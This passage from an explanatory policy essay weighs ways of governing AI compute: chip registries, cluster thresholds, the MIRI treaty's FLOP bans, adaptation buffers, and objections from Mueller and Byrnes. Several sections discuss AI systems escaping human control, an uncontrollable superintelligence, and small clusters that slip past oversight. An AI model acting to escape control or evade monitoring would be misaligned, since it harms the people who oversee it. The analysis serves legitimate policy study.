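| All chips scoring 4,800 or more | RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 | Also private owners | Cards built to score just under the line |
| Clusters above a set speed | Any model, if enough are connected | Cluster operators | Unreported clusters and scattered cards |

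#### Datacenter chips only

This design costs the least for the coverage it gives. The owners are mostly companies, so it reveals little about people's private lives, though Ansari notes that oppressive governments could misuse any chip registry. But it depends on the label a manufacturer gives a product, so a warehouse with a thousand rebuilt RTX 4090s would not appear in the registry, even though it would have the speed of about 170 H100s.

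#### All chips above a performance line

A performance threshold would apply however a card is labeled, but it would also cover people who bought a card to play games. Suppose one in 50 of the graphics cards sold each year scored above 4,800. The registry would gain 700,000 entries a year, or 3.5 million over five years. By the CNAS formula, officials could look for 10,000 missing cards with about 1,600 inspections a year. At the paper's estimate of $200 per inspection, that would cost only about $320,000 a year.

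The larger problem would be bad records. If 5% of owners had sold or thrown away a card without reporting it, about 80 of the 1,600 inspections would fail for innocent reasons, while four or five would fail because the card was one of the missing 10,000. CNAS also cites a failure rate of 2.5% a year for consumer GPUs, which would mean recording nearly 90,000 broken cards annually. A government list of homes containing a $6,500 graphics card would also be useful to burglars.

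Manufacturers can also design cards to score just below the 4,800 threshold, as Nvidia did with one that scores 4,750. A fixed threshold would gradually cover more ordinary cards. The RTX 5080 scores about 3,600, so a card in its class could cross 4,800 within a generation or two.

#### Clusters only

The revoked US executive order required reporting of clusters in a single datacenter that ran faster than 10^20 operations per second and had network links above 100 gigabits per second. Reaching that speed in 16-bit arithmetic would have taken around 477,000 RTX 5090s. A much lower threshold, such as 16 H100-equivalents, would cover a warehouse of rebuilt gaming cards without requiring any ordinary gamer to report.

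Operators who don't report are hard to find. Ansari thinks electricity monitoring can already detect large computing sites, but it can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing without further evidence. A cluster of 76 cards draws no more power than many small businesses. Cards in separate homes would not count as a cluster under a definition like the executive order's, no matter how many there were.

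The best balance is probably a registry of datacenter chips combined with a cluster rule that counts every kind of card. The registry would give officials an independent check on the biggest operators, and the rule would make it illegal to avoid oversight by filling a building with gaming cards. Neither would cover someone with eight RTX 5090s at home, which amount to 1.7 H100-equivalents. Covering that person would require something like the performance-line registry, which would include many private owners.

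#### Counting memory as well as speed

The number of gaming cards a cluster rule allows depends on what the rule measures. Matching 16 H100s takes 76 RTX 5090s by 16-bit speed, but only 40 by memory and 30 by memory bandwidth. A rule that applied once a cluster reached any of these three limits would therefore start at 30 cards, less than half as many as a rule based on speed alone.

A memory limit on single cards makes sense if the concern is people running powerful models, which depends mainly on memory size and bandwidth. It makes less sense for training, where speed and the links between cards matter more. It would also cover old hardware. The RTX 3090 of 2020 has an export score of only about 2,270, but it has 24 GB of memory, the same as the RTX 4090. A 24 GB limit would cover both, along with many secondhand cards whose owners manufacturers could not identify.

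## Whether a delay is enough, and the case for stricter limits

Neither a registry of datacenter chips nor a cluster rule would cover someone with eight gaming cards at home, and better algorithms will increase what that person can train. Some researchers think governments can accept this gap for now, because the worst dangers should appear in large clusters first. Others want limits strict enough to stop the algorithms from improving. A few people doubt that regulating computing power makes sense at all.

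### Why new dangers should appear in large clusters first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe a model's performance, p, as the result of two conversions:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent on training compute, f_h converts money into FLOP, and f_a converts FLOP into performance. Chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, so each year the same money buys more FLOP and the same number of FLOP yields better performance.

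One consequence is that a fixed level of performance costs less, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The other consequence, the performance effect, is that a fixed budget buys a better model. People who worry about gaming cards are usually thinking of the access effect, but companies with large clusters benefit from the performance effect at the same time.

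Suppose a company trains with 10^26 FLOP, the owner of eight RTX 5090s trains with 1.85 × 10^22 FLOP over a year, and algorithms improve threefold a year for both. The owner can match the company's present model after about 7.8 years. By then the same improvements will have made the company's 10^26 FLOP 5,400 times as effective as they are now, so the company will be as far ahead as before. In practice its lead would probably grow, because large companies keep raising their budgets and have become more secretive. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023.

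New abilities, including dangerous ones, should therefore appear first at the few companies that spend the most. Governments can require those companies to test for these abilities and share what they find. Smaller companies will be able to train models with the same abilities later, and individuals later still. Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of the largest developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

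They also describe cases in which this fails. Some tasks have a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. Near a ceiling, the leaders stop pulling ahead and everyone else catches up. If a model needs only a certain amount of skill to help someone make a known pathogen, a much better model elsewhere does not make the first one safe.

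Specialised models are another exception. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, which a single RTX 5090 could do in two weeks. Similar tools could help design biological weapons, and a regulator who watched only the largest clusters would miss their training.

### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts that dangerous abilities will spread and asks how to use the time before they do. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A government with a frontier target wants to watch whichever systems are most advanced, which it can do by watching the largest clusters. A government with a fixed-capability target wants to keep one ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, out of the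 wrong hands. That gets harder every year because the ability gets cheaper.

Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Toner thinks export controls on chips are similarly useless for stopping someone from stacking eight GPUs in a basement, though they can limit how many countries and companies build world-class clusters.

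The alternative is to treat the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society knows what is coming and can prepare. For cyberattacks, preparation could mean using the best models to build defensive software before attackers get equally good ones. For biological attacks, it could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing broader vaccines. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make a related case for reducing the harm an ability does once it has spread, because controlling who develops it becomes less feasible as developers multiply.

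#### Whether months are enough

The length of the buffer depends on how people get the ability. Someone who has to train a model at home may need years to catch up, as in the example above, but anyone who can download one only has to wait for a company to release it. The best models that run on a single card have recently trailed the frontier by about six months to a year or more. This shorter period is the one that matters for misuse by individuals, so companies that publish their models' parameters affect the length of the buffer more than people who train on gaming cards.

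Six months is long enough to fix many software flaws, but short for replacing old control systems at power companies and far too short for developing a universal flu vaccine. Toner concedes that a buffer may be too brief or the necessary changes too hard, and that new techniques could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Toner supports delaying some open releases to gain time, and also better forecasts of which abilities are coming, because a buffer helps little until someone notices it has begun.

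Defence may also fail for reasons other than a lack of time. Large companies can run better models, and many more copies of them, to look for weaknesses before attackers do. Pilz and colleagues think this could work in computer security but note that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker model. Once a model runs on local hardware, its developer can no longer see what users ask it or cut off their access. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* concludes that safeguards modelled on nuclear inspections are no longer enough against someone using such a model to develop a weapon of mass destruction.

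Toner's argument covers misuse by people and leaves out the danger that AI systems escape human control. Toner is much less confident that adaptation would work against that danger. Pilz and colleagues see the same problem. If the leading companies built an uncontrollable model and refused to deploy it, falling costs would still bring others closer to building one, so a delay would help only if someone solved the control problem in the meantime.

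### A ban above 10^24 FLOP

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Barnett, start from that danger. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty led by the United States and China. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues believe that building it with anything like current methods could lead to human extinction, and that even a 10% chance of this would justify stopping for decades if necessary.

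| Activity | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with limited exceptions |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned, with limited exceptions |
| Any training run | Above 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Owning a cluster | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

Developers of a run above 10^22 FLOP would have to show inspectors all of their code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run, and it could use only techniques on an official list. Countries would have 120 days to move their larger clusters into declared facilities and register the chips, then update the register every 90 days. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified that it had been destroyed.

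The draft also closes several gaps in existing laws. It counts operations in any number format, and its cluster limit applies to memory as well as speed. The limit covers chips "networked to perform workloads together", which on a plain reading would include a training run across many people's homes. In an emergency, the treaty's technical body could lower the thresholds for up to 30 days without waiting for governments to agree.

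The limit of 16 H100-equivalents is meant to work with the limits on training. At 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years, so someone with undeclared chips could easily do small runs but would have to wait years to complete a banned one. Eight RTX 5090s would take around six and a half months to reach 10^22 FLOP and 54 years to reach 10^24. A year-long run on them would pass 10^22 FLOP and so need permission, but nobody would be monitoring the cards.

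#### The eight-GPU line

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, suggest an even lower limit in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They would make it illegal for an individual to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. They defend this in *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, part of the book's online supplement, on the grounds that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They believe everyone will die if the limit is too high, whereas a limit that is too low would stop a few people from working on interesting projects, and nine H100s would cost those people at least $270,000 anyway.

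The eight GPUs are datacenter chips with the combined 16-bit speed of about 38 RTX 5090s, so even this rule would affect almost no one who owns gaming cards. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, another part of the supplement, governments could probably find and monitor the relevant facilities with little effect on consumer hardware.

That expectation is easier to accept for the largest sites. A datacenter with 100,000 chips uses as much electricity as a small city and is visible to satellites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Both proposed limits are well below 100 chips. The agreement would rely on sales records, informants and police work to find small clusters, and Scher and colleagues decided against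 requiring registration of every loose chip.

The technology for checking what declared chips are doing is not ready either. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as tamper-proof counters on each chip, are the least mature. By one estimate, they need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to become widespread. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site or the chips would have to be switched off.

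### Why the limits extend to research

No hardware limit stays effective if algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, so the largest cluster a government can safely ignore shrinks at the same rate. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents would fall to 1.8 after two years, or about eight RTX 5090s, and to 0.2 after four years, or about one RTX 5090. They doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and write that "it is certainly not morally desirable to do so", so they would restrict research into better algorithms instead.

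The agreement would restrict work that makes general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also cover the design of more efficient AI chips and methods for training outside monitored facilities, which would include much of the research on low-communication training. Officials would classify each kind of work as controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled work, and nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

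The history of innovation on small hardware is good evidence that a compute limit alone would not stop this work. Barnett found that strict caps would still have allowed about half of the catalogued innovations, and argues that caps also need legal measures. The agreement's limits would have allowed a larger share. Between 18 and 25 of the 36 innovations took less than 10^22 FLOP in total, and the agreement counts each training run separately, so a project could use far more than 10^22 FLOP in total without needing approval.

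The evidence is weaker for the newest methods, since many of them took more compute to develop or help only in large runs, which the agreement would already ban. If most future progress is like this, the compute limits would prevent much of it, and the research clause could be narrower. But banning large runs would also push researchers towards methods that work at small scale.

#### Telling dangerous research from useful research

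Scher and colleagues would permit and encourage research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, as long as it does not advance general abilities. Several of the innovations that most affected today's models would have been hard to classify under that rule. The Transformer and byte-pair encoding papers were about translation, and the AlexNet paper was about classifying photographs. An official reading them when they appeared could reasonably have approved all three as work on applications.

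A rule broad enough to stop them would have covered a large part of machine learning, including many useful projects that led to nothing dangerous. This is probably the most serious practical problem with the research clause. The history of research on small hardware makes it worse, because small, cheap projects are numerous and their importance often becomes clear only after someone applies their results at a much larger scale.

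#### The cost to science and liberty

Enforcement would mean monitoring people. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers who used to work on restricted topics, tracking where they work now, and placing American and Chinese auditors inside some organisations. They estimate that the leading companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions more have basic technical knowledge of AI. Someone working at home with a few cards is more likely to be in one of these larger groups.

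Stricter limits have precedents, though not all are reassuring. In 1975, biologists agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Under a 1946 American law, information about nuclear weapons is secret as soon as anyone produces it, even a private citizen. Courts have still not settled whether that is compatible with free speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it. The United States also treated encryption as a military technology until 1996, which held back its use in ordinary products.

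Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, and they propose to limit abuse by defining the authorities' powers narrowly and giving several countries a say. They also argue that the present course is more dangerous, because whoever first controlled a superintelligence, possibly as few as one to ten people, might gain unmatched power. That argument will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is likely soon.

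Tracking chips is less intrusive than tracking researchers, though critics sometimes conflate the two. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends a different plan, under which China and the United States would each know where the other's chips are without having to trust each other. The comparison with a surveillance state fits poorly when most of the chips are in company datacenters, but much better once the rules cover research or home computers.

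The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* objects to the nuclear comparison itself. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy, constant spending and even military confrontation. Nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb depends on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Large clusters are a similar bottleneck, but an algorithm that fits in a short paper is not.

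Supporters answer that a research ban can be useful without being complete. According to the book's supplement, most scientists do not want to break the law, and those who did would have to work without funding, publication or most of their colleagues. That is plausible for human researchers, but a released model that could do the research itself would not need any of those things. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. That judgement has quickly become less reliable, because AI now does a growing share of the research at leading companies.

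### Whether compute is the right thing to regulate

Milton Mueller, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology who studies internet governance, rejects the starting point of all these proposals. In *It's just distributed computing*, he argues that "artificial intelligence" is a label for many different applications of machine learning, all of which run on the same worldwide system of computers. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he divides that system into computing devices, networks, digitised data and software. On this view, AI is something the system has always done to some degree, and the problems people now blame on AI had already appeared as the internet grew.

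So nobody can draw a clear line between governing AI and governing computing in general. Mueller expects attempts to do so either to be unworkable or to require an extraordinary centralisation of power. Gaming cards illustrate the difficulty, since the same chip can render a game or train a neural network. Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, which is why they base their limit on a cluster's speed and memory.

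The usual reply is that an imprecise line can still be useful. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues for regulating compute rather than data or algorithms because officials can detect it, deny it to particular people and measure it. An article in Lawfare adds that nobody can acquire or use tens of thousands of advanced chips without attracting attention. These points answer Mueller well for frontier training, where the equipment looks nothing like an ordinary person's computer. They are much weaker for eight gaming cards, which are measurable but hard to detect and easy to buy. Mueller's objection is therefore stronger against low limits than against high ones.

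#### A brain-like method

Steven Byrnes, who studies how lessons from the brain apply to AI safety, gives a technical reason to expect compute oversight to fail. His *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) defends the old idea that a small team using very little compute could build a system that rapidly becomes superintelligent. Most AI safety researchers now consider this unlikely because recent progress has come from huge training runs at large companies.

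Byrnes thinks those runs reflect the limits of language models, which get most of their power from imitating human writing. Byrnes describes the human cortex, the outer part of the brain, as a fairly uniform learning system that starts out knowing almost nothing. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and evolution changed it little after humans and chimpanzees separated. Yet it enabled people to invent farming, science and computers. Byrnes infers that a powerful and fairly simple learning algorithm exists, and that researchers playing with small models may find it. Byrnes guesses that a system with human-level ability and speed would need about one gaming card, even for training.

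If that is right, every threshold discussed so far is irrelevant to the most dangerous system. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would fail if such a method succeeded, which is one reason they also want the power to restrict research outside deep learning.

One objection is that someone would already have found an algorithm this valuable. Byrnes admits that such oversights are rare but gives examples of inventions that could have come much earlier, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. Neuroscientists have also studied the cortex for a long time without extracting its algorithm. Several designs quite unlike the Transformer now perform about as well without clearly beating it. This may mean that progress depends more on scale than on finding the right design, or equally that all of these designs share a limitation the brain lacks.

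The hardware estimate is uncertain too. A human brain performs roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP over a lifetime of learning, by one estimate. Eight RTX 5090s at 40% utilisation would need about 14 years to do that much, and one card would need more than a century. One card would be enough only if the brain does much less useful arithmetic than this, or if the artificial version learns more efficiently. Even if Byrnes is right about the algorithm, a company with a large cluster could run it faster, or run many copies, as soon as it learned of the method. The first small team might have only a short lead, but that could be enough in Byrnes's scenario.

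### Evidence that would separate these views

The lag between frontier models and those that run on gaming cards matters most to the argument for buying time. An average lag over many benchmarks is a poor guide here, because an adaptation buffer concerns particular dangers. A better measure would use tests that developers cannot prepare for, and record when a frontier model first helps with a specific kind of attack and when a model on one gaming card first helps equally well. Defenders would also need to record how long they took to improve their defenses against that attack. If the fixes regularly arrived after the downloadable model, oversight of large clusters would give defenders warning but not enough time to put protections in place.

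The case for strict limits depends more on how far efficiency gains are tied to scale. If efficiency improves 1.46-fold a year, the rate left in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction after the move to Transformers, the safe cluster size would take about 11 years, rather than four, to shrink to one RTX 5090. Researchers could narrow this range by testing recent methods in runs of 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, which an owner of gaming cards could complete given enough time. Large gains in those runs would strengthen the argument for restricting research, while small gains would mean that a limit on clusters could last longer without such restrictions.

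Evidence on brain-like methods is harder to get, because years of failing to find one would not show that none exists. Scher and colleagues point out that people learn from far less data than current models do, which suggests that much more efficient algorithms are possible, but not that they are simple or close. A stronger sign would be a small team matching an older language model with a tiny fraction of its text and compute, without copying from a larger model. The team might see no reason to keep the result secret, and publishing it would give the method to everyone with a gaming card.
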